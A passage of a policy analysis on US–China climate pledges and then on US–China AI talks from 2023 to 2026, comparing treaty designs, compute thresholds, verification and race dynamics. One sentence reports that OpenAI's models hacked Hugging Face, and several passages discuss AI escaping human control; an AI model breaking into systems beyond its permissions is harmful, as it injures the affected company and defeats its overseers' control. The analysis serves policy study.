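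American conduct may still have affected how much China offered. In 2014 American negotiators persuaded China to publish its goal for non-fossil energy, but in 2025 no American envoy was pressing China for more than 10%. Without records of the Chinese government's deliberations, we cannot know whether an envoy would have succeeded. China's own climate policy also had limits. EESI's *COP31 Dispatch* (2026), a newsletter from a Washington environmental institute, reports that while delegates in Antalya argued over language on fossil fuels, Xi met Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, where the three supported producing more refined petroleum.

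### The 2014 pledges against the results

| Pledge of November 2014 | Latest result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| United States: emissions 26–28% below the 2005 level by 2025 | About 18% below in 2025 | Missed |
| China: carbon dioxide emissions peak around 2030 | Roughly flat from early 2024 to the end of 2025 | Not yet due, but on course |
| China: about 20% of energy from non-fossil sources by 2030 | Just under 20% in 2024, rising by almost a point a year | Met about five years early |

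The American figure is a private estimate because the government has stopped reporting. Robbie Andrew, a Norwegian researcher, told Carbon Brief that outsiders can "get pretty close" to the old official figures for carbon dioxide as long as the government keeps publishing detailed energy data. Other greenhouse gases and emissions from farming and forests are much harder to estimate. American negotiators at Copenhagen had worried about whether they could check China's figures, but by 2025 the United States had itself failed to file a report.

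The United States missed its emissions target by 8 to 10 percentage points. Trump's policies explain part of the shortfall, but the measures in place at the end of 2015 would not have met the target either. Emissions fell further than the State Department had expected at the time from those measures, mainly because power companies replaced coal with cheap natural gas, wind and solar. The Clean Power Plan never took effect, but by 2019 power plants had made the 30% cut that it had originally proposed for 2030.

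The United States is even further from meeting Biden's later pledge, which the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program gives as a cut of 50–52% by 2030. The country cut emissions by an average of 0.9 percentage points a year between 2005 and 2025, and would now need to cut them by more than 6 points a year to meet the target. Trump's government has since repealed the finding that allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act, so a new president would have to rebuild the legal basis for such rules as well as rejoin the treaties.

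China's results are better, but its 2014 emissions pledge was undemanding. If emissions have peaked, the peak was around 12 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about a fifth above the level C2ES's 2015 comparison suggested for China with new policies. A country can keep its promise about the date of the peak and still emit far more than expected. Two years of flat emissions also do not prove a peak, since a hot summer or a burst of heavy industry could push them up again.

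China built much more clean power than forecasters had expected. By the end of 2024 it had added nearly 1,300 gigawatts of wind and solar, more than the White House had thought it would need from all non-fossil sources by 2030. Yet the non-fossil share of its energy use rose only to about 20%, partly because total energy use kept growing and a gigawatt of solar panels produces much less electricity in a year than a gigawatt of nuclear power.

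### Coordinated entry, unconditional performance

The United States and China had coordinated their announcements and their entry into the Paris Agreement, but they had not agreed on what would happen if one of them stopped trying to meet its pledge. When the United States did so in 2017, China's pledge was unaffected, and China had no agreed way to respond.

The 2014 announcement did not release either country if the other gave up, and one reading is that this saved the agreement. If it had released them, Trump's speech would have freed China at once, and Chinese coal and steel interests would have had a good argument for using that freedom. Countries that had acted because the two largest emitters did might then have reconsidered too. Instead, Biden had a working agreement to return to in 2021, and according to Rutgers University's *Planetary Scientist Speaks Out on U.S. Pullout of Climate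 Treaty*, no other country had followed the United States out by January 2026.

China's domestic reasons for burning less coal weaken this argument somewhat, since China would probably have kept cutting its reliance on coal even if a clause had released it from its commitments. The absence of such a clause helped the agreement survive, but it does not explain why China met them.

The other reading is that the arrangement let the United States leave without losing much. China dropped no commitment when Trump withdrew, so the United States could free ride on the emissions that China avoided. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called the American absence "a missing link that weakened the whole", according to Saudi Gazette's *Guterres lauds 'day of hope' as US officially rejoins Paris climate accord* (2021). The harm to the United States was mainly to its reputation. Nevitt and Patel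 think that repeated exits have left allies and adversaries unable to rely on its commitments. Jake Schmidt of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, warned that a long absence could give reluctant governments an excuse for inaction.

But a condition on performance probably would not have kept Trump in the Paris Agreement. Such a condition deters a government only if it values what it would lose and believes the other side would really stop complying. Trump thought China's pledge was worthless, so he would not have minded losing it. A Chinese threat to burn more coal would also have been hard to believe, because the smoke would have polluted China's own cities. Since a condition could also have led China to leave, the first reading is the better one in this case.

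Congress might also be able to make leaving harder. In 2023 it passed a law barring a president from withdrawing from NATO unilaterally, and Biniaz told Carbon Brief that it could in theory do the same for the Climate Convention. She thought this politically unlikely and expected a dispute over whether such a law was constitutional. Such a law would restrain an American president without releasing China from any of its commitments.

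## US–China talks on AI and the demand that the other side move too, 2023–2026

By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to discuss AI regularly, to set up a channel for AI incidents, and to keep people in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither had promised to limit what its companies develop or published a signed agreement on AI. The evidence for what they agreed comes mostly from summaries that each government wrote separately and, for the latest summit, partly from television interviews.

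### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden's administration opened discussions with China on AI in 2023, and officials held the first formal talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. A Chinese foreign ministry official chaired them with one official from the State Department and one from the White House, according to China's account, as translated by the technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs. Both governments called the meeting "constructive", China Daily reported, but it produced no agreement.

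Chinese officials seem to have treated the talks mainly as a way to steady the overall relationship, much as they had treated climate talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing AI's risks. The drawback of the Chinese approach is that talks meant to improve relations are likely to stop when relations get worse, as John Kerry found in 2022 when China suspended the climate talks over Taiwan.

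A Chinese press release from August 2024, translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, pointed to a second round of talks. But the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington. The State Department post whose holder had helped lead the American side did not survive it either.

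Biden and Xi Jinping went a little further in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Asia Society, writing before the new talks of 2026, called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

The commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which leaves both militaries free to use AI in the systems that warn of an attack or carry orders. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two sides to consider AI's benefits as well. The presidents therefore probably gave up nothing they had planned to do.

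### The summits of May and September 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by an American president in nine years. On 19 May China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The two leaders signed nothing on AI (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026).

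The next summit was in Washington in September. A few days before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI, presumably meaning the first since the May agreement.

After the state visit, each government published a list of results. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in which the countries would discuss risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) has almost the same sentences, which is good evidence that negotiators had agreed on the wording. The White House said both sides had also agreed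 to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese text has "AI" wherever the American one has "SI".

The channel somewhat resembles the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, but neither list defines what counts as an incident. It is also unclear what each government would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. That summer, for example, OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that distributes open AI models. A government could treat such an event as a matter between two companies or as the kind of incident the channel is meant for.

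Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, soon wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, though it was not specifically about AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

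### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Accounts differ on what they agreed about AI.

Trump told NBC that both leaders thought some minimum guardrails would be good but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

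In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This is Xi's own remark rather than a joint decision, and Xinhua attributes no remarks about AI to Trump. The account does not mention guardrails or the exchange that the two governments had scheduled for that month.

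Bessent made the most specific claim a day later, when he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with the technology, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement released after the talks contains this. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

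Bessent also described the understanding in two different ways. He first referred to "any" military decision, then said that no "major" military operation should begin without a human. A drone that picked its own target in a border skirmish would break the first rule but probably not the second. The word "involved" is also vague. An officer who approves a list of a thousand targets in an afternoon is involved in choosing them, but may not have looked closely at any of them.

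| Meeting | Result on AI | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views | Official accounts |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Affirmation by both presidents |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreement to hold a government dialogue | Chinese foreign ministry announcement |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | Matching official summaries |
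| Shenzhen, November 2026 | AI should remain under human control | Xi's remark in China's official account |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Minimum guardrails, undefined | Trump's spoken claim |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's spoken claim |

The September results are the best documented, because both governments published them in nearly the same words. Bessent's result would matter most if it were confirmed, but so far the only evidence for it is one American official's description of a private meeting. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put that result in writing.

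### American arguments about holding back

A government that limits its own AI companies may let a rival overtake it, a risk it could avoid by agreeing to limits only if the rival accepted them too. Trump opposed any limits, whether or not China accepted them. On 24 September, hours before he met Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Two days earlier, he had told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI.

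Trump did claim that China agreed with him. Xi gave a different impression that day at the White House, where he said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as some openness to setting boundaries. Trump sounds more cooperative in the Chinese record of their private meeting, which has him saying that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should work together more closely on it. Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) reports that the White House had not published its own record by the next morning.

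The incident channel is compatible with Trump's refusal because it does not require either country to slow down. Bessent, who negotiated the channel, also argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead. He called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that were being used in cyberattacks.

On 23 September the heads of two leading American AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, went beyond calls for a US–China channel and asked the UN Security Council for shared international rules. Amodei proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to check each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. "No leader, no company, and no nation can manage this alone," he said, as reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly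 talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

Altman said that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Roytburg thought this undercut the industry's usual argument that its companies are in a race they cannot leave. OpenAI's example does show that a company can slow down without waiting for an international agreement. But the company can speed up again when a rival gets close, unlike a government that has accepted a binding limit. The companies also have a commercial interest in the rules they propose, since a few rich firms can most easily afford extensive testing and verification.

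Chris McGuire, a former official in the Biden administration, has come closer to proposing an explicit exchange. He wants safety agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objected that this would turn the dialogue into something like an arms control negotiation. The analyst Paul Triolo suggested a more limited plan, in which the governments would define red lines for matters such as cyber operations and model theft. Brookings thought even this was more than the next phase of talks could deliver.

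### The case against signing

Shortly before the May summit, the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, argued that the United States should talk to China about AI but sign nothing. It feared that China would not match American restraint, and that if the United States limited its own firms, other countries could use the time to catch up or move ahead.

R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* relies on two precedents. In 1922 the United States, Japan and three other naval powers agreed to limit the tonnage of their battleships. Japan left the system in 1934 and built without restriction, after the other countries had spent years planning their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly built one of the largest such weapons programmes in history.

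The institute thinks both problems are worse for AI. A model's abilities are harder to measure than a ship's tonnage, and a research programme that obeys a treaty may look just like one that breaks it. The institute would accept voluntary norms and a crisis hotline, because neither would hold back American companies if China cheated.

The two precedents support different conclusions. Japan left openly, so the other powers knew they had to respond and had mainly lost time. The Soviet case is more worrying for AI because the countries that kept the ban did not expect the breach. But it is a reason to reject promises that nobody can check, not all signed agreements. It is easier to find and count large data centres, for example, than to measure the abilities of the models inside them.

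The institute also complained that China had sent diplomats rather than technical experts to the Biden-era talks, and that Trump had put the Treasury in charge of his talks. The first complaint is somewhat overstated, because although foreign ministry officials led the Chinese delegation in Geneva, China's science ministry and several other agencies took part.

### China's official position and its experts

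Chinese leaders endorse cooperation on AI safety in general terms. In the Chinese record of the September meeting, Xi says that the two countries may compete but should cooperate even more, and that they can jointly prevent the misuse of AI. In May the foreign ministry said that the two leading AI powers should both promote AI development and improve AI governance. China does not offer in any of these statements to limit its AI if the United States limits its own.

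Xi's clearest demand is about access to technology. He told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other". This was probably aimed at American export controls on advanced chips, which China says hold back its companies. Roytburg reported that loosening them was one of Xi's main requests in September. Instead, on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls, including on chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent. Xi met Trump anyway and again called for cooperation on safety, so he does not seem to have made talks conditional on access to chips. China might still make a commitment to limit AI conditional on that access, because a country that is behind in chips has more to fear from a limit that would keep it behind.

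China has also won support from other countries for its approach. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and presented it to developing countries as a way to share AI. One founding member, Pakistan, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

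Chinese experts are more specific than their government about where to begin, and their ambitions are modest. One scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and prefers narrow topics on which the countries clearly share a risk. She suggests joint exercises, channels for reporting incidents and technical exchanges on how to test models. She also worries that a government could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack.

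An article from Tsinghua CISS identifies preventing misuse by people outside government as the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, starting with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Amodei would also start there. Such work is easier partly because neither country has to fall behind to do it. Each would want to keep terrorists from using AI to make a biological weapon even if the other did nothing. But neither can solve the problem alone, because anyone can download a dangerous model that a company in the other country has released openly.

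In an assessment of the May summit, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising and credited the two presidents with moving AI into a more pragmatic dialogue.

### The senators' letter and the condition of 1997

On 23 September 2026, the day before Trump and Xi met in Washington, 17 senators wrote to Trump asking him to negotiate a formal AI agreement with China. One of them was Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. They wanted the talks to cover standards for developing and testing models, oversight of them, human control over autonomous systems, and technical means of verifying that both sides complied. They wrote that the two countries' guardrails would "serve as a standard" for the rest of the world, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

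In their letter, the 17 senators told Trump what he should seek. They spoke only for themselves and set no formal condition, whereas in the Byrd-Hagel Resolution the Senate voted on what the president should not sign. The 17 plainly expected an agreement to bind both countries, but they did not ask Trump to refuse limits on American companies until China accepted the same limits.

Trump's statements set no such condition either, since he rejected limits without saying that a Chinese offer would change his mind. Kratsios restricted what the talks may lead to by ruling out global governance, but he did not demand that China act. A Chinese negotiator could learn from these statements that Washington is divided over whether to have limits at all, but not what China would have to accept before the United States agreed to any.

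## Making an AI agreement depend on both the United States and China

If the United States and China were each willing to limit AI only if the other did, their negotiators would have to decide where to write that condition. The Paris Agreement offers one model, a threshold that counts each country's share of emissions. For AI, the closest equivalent is a share of computing power, because developers need large numbers of specialised chips to train and run advanced models.

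### A Paris-style threshold for computing power

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by the research group Epoch AI. By another measure, Epoch AI estimates that in May 2025 China had 15% of the performance of the world's large AI clusters and the United States had about three quarters. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts chips by owner instead, and gives Chinese companies just over 5% at the end of 2025 and five American companies more than 70%.

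Suppose the United States has 70% of the total and China 15%, and a treaty copies the Paris rule, so that it takes effect once 55 countries with 55% of the total have joined. The United States could block the treaty, because all other countries together have only 30%, so China could not be bound unless the United States was too. China could not block it, because the other countries have 85%. The United States would meet the 55% share by itself, so if it joined along with 54 countries that had no AI industry, the treaty would bind it and not China, which is what the Senate objected to in 1997.

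Negotiators could raise the threshold until China's share mattered too. How well that worked would depend on which estimate they used.

| Estimated shares | Lowest whole-number threshold at which China can block | What other countries must add to the US and Chinese shares |
|---|---|---|
| United States 70%, China 15% | 86% | 1 of their 15 points |
| United States 72%, China 10% | 91% | 9 of their 18 points |
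| United States 70%, China 5% | 96% | 21 of their 25 points |

If China has 15%, a threshold of 86% makes both countries essential and gives other countries little power to obstruct. If China has 5%, the threshold needed to make both essential is so high that other countries with just over 4 points between them could block a treaty that the United States and China both wanted.

Nobody knows China's share well enough to choose between these rows. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 5% figure excludes these chips, and including them would raise it to about 7%. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds because so much of the country's computing infrastructure is hidden. China would have to declare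 its smuggled chips for them to count towards a veto.

The shares may also change quickly. The Paris Agreement could rely on a fixed table of emissions shares because national emissions change slowly. Epoch AI found that new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. If the total stock grew at that rate, a table of shares would cover only about 16% of the chips in use two years later.

### Naming both countries, and two alternatives

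An agreement could avoid all this counting with a clause saying that it enters into force only once the United States and China have both ratified it. The precedent is the 1996 Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which must be ratified by 44 listed states before it enters into force. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* notes that the United States has not ratified the treaty, which is part of the reason it has never entered into force.

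The two governments could also leave the condition out of the text and deposit their documents together, as they did in Hangzhou. Or they could sign a bilateral agreement first and open it to other countries later.

| Design | One of the two refuses | One delays to extract a price | One leaves later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% share threshold | Cannot start without the United States, but can start without China | Only the United States can hold up the treaty | Continues for the others |
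| Clause naming both | Binds nobody | Either can hold up every country that has joined | Continues, unless the text says otherwise |
| Joint deposit, no clause | The other can stay out or join anyway | Each can delay the ceremony, but not necessarily the treaty | Continues for the others |
| Bilateral agreement, opened later | No agreement | Each can hold up only the other | Ends if nobody else has joined; otherwise depends on the text |

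A clause naming the United States and China as required ratifiers gives the strongest protection against being bound alone, but is also the most open to abuse. Russia could demand concessions under Kyoto only after the American exit had made its ratification necessary, whereas a named state can do so from the start. When two states are named, their leverage partly cancels out because each can answer a new demand with one of its own. The delay hurts the countries that have already ratified. The bargaining would be shorter with a deadline after which the treaty lapses or the others may start without the missing state, but a state that never wanted the treaty could wait for the deadline to pass.

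A joint deposit needs less drafting and gives both governments more freedom. But it depends on both leaders wanting to go ahead, and it gives other countries no assurance that either will.

If neither country objects to the substance, the bilateral agreement seems the best of the four options. It automatically requires both countries, and no third country can demand concessions in return for letting it take effect. But other governments would have to accept rules they had no part in writing.

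These rules do little to address a later exit. The two countries would also need to make their limits conditional on each other's compliance, for example through a clause that lets either country suspend its limits as soon as the other leaves the agreement or breaks its own. The Paris Agreement survived without such a clause, but an AI agreement probably would not, because a country that kept to its limits while its rival developed AI without any might fall behind permanently.

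*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow the closest precedent. One of them, New START, shows how such a condition can go wrong. Russia suspended its participation during a five-year extension, alleging that the United States had broken the treaty. A government looking for an excuse would make the same accusation as an honest one, so a suspension clause needs an agreed way to establish the facts.

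### A draft with two countries in charge

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed proposal of this kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects catastrophe if developers use present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task.

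The draft agreement would ban any training run using more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Countries would have to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored buildings. The draft would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. These limits are severe. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the computation that the ban would allow.

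An Executive Council would run the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members, and it could act only by consensus. Each could also veto decisions of the technical body that checks compliance. In an emergency, the head of that body could act alone to change the limits, but only for thirty days. The arrangement assures each country that the other cannot rewrite the rules without its consent. It also avoids a dispute over how much authority the United Nations should have, which Camp and Bachman (2025) describe in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*.

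But consensus also applies to short-notice inspections of suspected sites, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Either could apparently also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. To compensate, the draft has both countries run their own intelligence efforts and lets any member with credible evidence act against a violator. Sanctions are the preferred response, but the draft allows sabotage and military strikes as a last resort, and relying on these in place of inspections is dangerous between two nuclear powers.

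An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the permanent members of the UN Security Council five of the 15 seats on its council. A majority could order an inspection, so neither the United States nor China could block one alone. A majority could also outvote both countries on most other questions, which would make this version harder for either to accept.

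Neither version appears to specify what would bring the agreement into force. The newer draft dates its first review conference from its "entry into force", but MIRI's *Summary* describes all fifteen articles and mentions no rule for when that happens. Under the general law of treaties, an agreement without such a rule takes effect once every state that negotiated it has consented. If only the United States and China had negotiated, this default would make the agreement depend on both of them without a special clause, but if fifty countries had, any one of them could keep it from taking effect.

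Under the draft, a member could withdraw on a year's notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. During that year it would have to surrender or disable all its covered clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. By Epoch AI's estimate of where chips have gone since 2022, the United States would give up about seven times as much computing power as China would. After a country left, other members could still act against it if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence.

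The United States lost little by leaving the Paris Agreement, whereas this draft would require a country to hand over its chips before leaving. But a government that left in order to race would be unlikely to comply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, citing North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted sanctions in order to have nuclear weapons. They mention stronger measures that their draft does not use. For example, each country could hold a switch that permanently disabled the other's clusters, or chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences.

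Under the withdrawal article, one country's withdrawal also does not release the other. If the United States left, China would remain bound by the limits until it gave its own year's notice and surrendered its chips. This is consistent with the drafters' belief that nobody should build superintelligence, even if a rival is trying to. But a government that accepted limits only because its rival did would find this rule very hard to agree to.

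Scher and colleagues do not expect anyone to sign this agreement soon. They sketch a path in which the two countries begin with a joint declaration, then set up secure channels and warn each other of large training runs, and only then negotiate limits. The incident channel of September 2026 would belong to the second stage.

### Limits that wait for danger

Other proposals make the limits themselves conditional. In the South China Morning Post in 2025, Otto Barten urged Trump and Xi to sign a treaty that would restrict AI only when models came too close to posing a global threat. The idea builds on if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example of a "tripwire" for such a commitment. If a model's coaching could give an attacker a substantial chance of making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer could release the model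 only in ways that reliably prevented such coaching.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) compares earlier drafts and turns the idea into a proposed treaty. Developers using more than a set amount of computing power would face audits, and a network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause, according to a summary, *New AI safety treaty paper out*. *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*, which presented the idea earlier, suggests allowing a general-purpose model if its developer can show that the risk of losing control of it is below, say, 0.002% a year, a standard borrowed from nuclear reactors. There is no accepted method for calculating that risk for an AI model.

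Computing power is easier to check, and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* relies on it. Developers would need safeguards to exceed a "Danger Threshold" and could not exceed a "Moratorium Threshold". But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by about two thirds a year. At that rate, a fixed threshold would soon permit much more capable models.

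Waiting for danger makes it easier to join, because neither country gives up anything at first. The agreement would still need one of the entry rules above to be mutual. Waiting also moves the hardest bargaining to the moment of danger. Suppose American developers reach the tripwire in March and Chinese developers would reach it in September. If the limit applies to each country separately, the Americans must stop in March while China spends six months catching up. If the first model to reach the tripwire stops both countries, China stays six months behind for as long as the pause lasts. Both governments can see this in advance, and each would press for the version that suited it.

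### When matching is enough, and when cheating pays

Whether an agreement would last depends on what each government could gain by breaking it. Two tables show the difference this makes, using invented numbers. Each cell gives the result for the United States first and China second, and higher numbers are better.

**Restraint pays if matched**

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
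| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

**Cheating pays regardless**

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **United States races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The tables differ only in the value of racing alone, which is 2 in one and 5 in the other. When it is 2, a government that expects the other to hold back does best by holding back too. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. But a government that expects the other to race will race too, since 1 is better than 0. With these numbers, holding back is worthwhile only if a government thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. A naming clause or a joint deposit can give both governments that confidence at the start.

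When racing alone is worth 5, each government does better by racing no matter what the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. A joint ceremony would not change that, because both governments would still have a reason to cheat immediately afterward.

Writers disagree about which table describes AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites Katzke and Futerman, and Young, who argue that an AI race is a trust dilemma because it raises the risk of a great-power war or of losing control of the technology, either of which would hurt the winner too. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas. In its scenario about autonomous weapons, a government does best by accelerating while its rival keeps to the limit.

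The disagreement is mostly about how dangerous advanced AI is. A leader who expects superintelligence to escape control has little to gain from building it first, while one who expects to control it has a great deal to gain. The two governments may also judge the danger differently. If Washington believed it would benefit from cheating, Beijing would race too once it realized this, even if it would have preferred that both sides hold back.

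Verification can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability *p*, after which both countries race and get 1. A government that cheats can then expect 5(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 5 − 4*p*. Restraint is worth 3, so it is the better choice once *p* is above one half. The more a government thinks a lead is worth, the more reliable the inspections have to be. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 5, *p* would have to be above three quarters.

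The checks also have to be quick. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between the two countries and finds that an agreement holds only while each has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. It discusses a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, under which the two would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matched the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Every chip they added before the pause could shorten the time a secret project needed. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which studies how to build checks into chips, a country that cheated might have only hours to do something decisive if the checks ran close to real time.

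### How far the climate comparison goes

Several writers have proposed using the climate treaties as a model, usually with changes. Palacio (2026), in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, would keep the voluntary commitments and regular updates of Paris and add independent testing, limits and verification, as in nuclear treaties. She also proposes political bodies that can impose consequences on those who ignore their commitments. That would remedy the main weakness of Paris, but it would also prevent a president from joining without Congress, as Obama did with Paris. A president would almost certainly need new laws to ban large training runs or restrict research.

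Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, takes his lesson from Kyoto, where he thinks negotiators were too optimistic about what American politicians would ratify. Members of Congress still objected to China's developing-country status in 2023, when the House of Representatives unanimously passed the PRC Is Not a Developing Country Act. Perlo says the comparison is weakened because the old dispute over China's status did not involve national security in the way that AI does.

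Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* is more doubtful. It warns that the United States and China may be less willing to regulate themselves on AI than on climate, and that governments can promise too little under the Paris Agreement because they expect no penalty. It reports that most experts who compare the two fields prefer a scientific body like the IPCC to a treaty, but it still considers a treaty worth attempting.

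**Private developers.** An AI agreement would have far fewer companies to regulate than a climate agreement. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by someone who has spent a career on climate change, contrasts billions of emitters with a handful of leading AI developers and suggests this might make AI the easier problem. A student essay, China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, counts about two dozen organisations at the frontier in both countries, most of them close to the state. But it adds that the opportunity is closing, partly because neither government can recall a model once a company has released it openly. Another difficulty, according to *Notes from the other existential risk*, is that AI promises large benefits, such as curing cancer, that nobody ever claimed for fossil fuels.

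**The value of a lead.** A lead in AI could bring military and intelligence advantages, whereas a country that burns more coal than it promised may sell cheaper steel but does not gain power over its rivals. An AI lead might also grow by itself if AI took over AI research, a possibility that Scher and colleagues take seriously. The prisoner's dilemma therefore threatens an AI agreement more than it threatened the Paris Agreement. China also wanted cleaner air, which made it fairly likely to keep its climate pledge when the United States withdrew. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a government's own fear of losing control of AI, but neither government has yet shown enough of that fear to hold back alone.

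**Unequal starting positions.** The Senate worried in 1997 that China would grow while the United States held back. The United States is ahead in AI, so the form of the limit matters even more. If both countries froze their computing power at today's level, the United States would keep about seven times as much as China. An equal ceiling would remove that advantage, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the costs of their plan. China could again argue that a country that started late deserves room to catch up, and Americans could answer as they did in the 1990s.

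**Speed.** If new computing capacity kept doubling every nine months, it would grow about a hundredfold in the five years between rounds of Paris pledges. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Even the one-year notice period in their draft agreement is twice that long.

**Secrecy and verification.** Large data centres are at least as easy to find as power stations. Satellites can detect the buildings, power lines and waste heat of sites with more than about 10,000 H100s. Smaller sites are harder to spot and could still be used to break the rules, given enough time. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100,000 H100s would pass the draft's training limit in under three hours, 1,000 in 12 days and 100 in about four months. A single hidden AI project might defeat the purpose of an agreement,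 whereas a hidden coal plant makes little difference to the climate.

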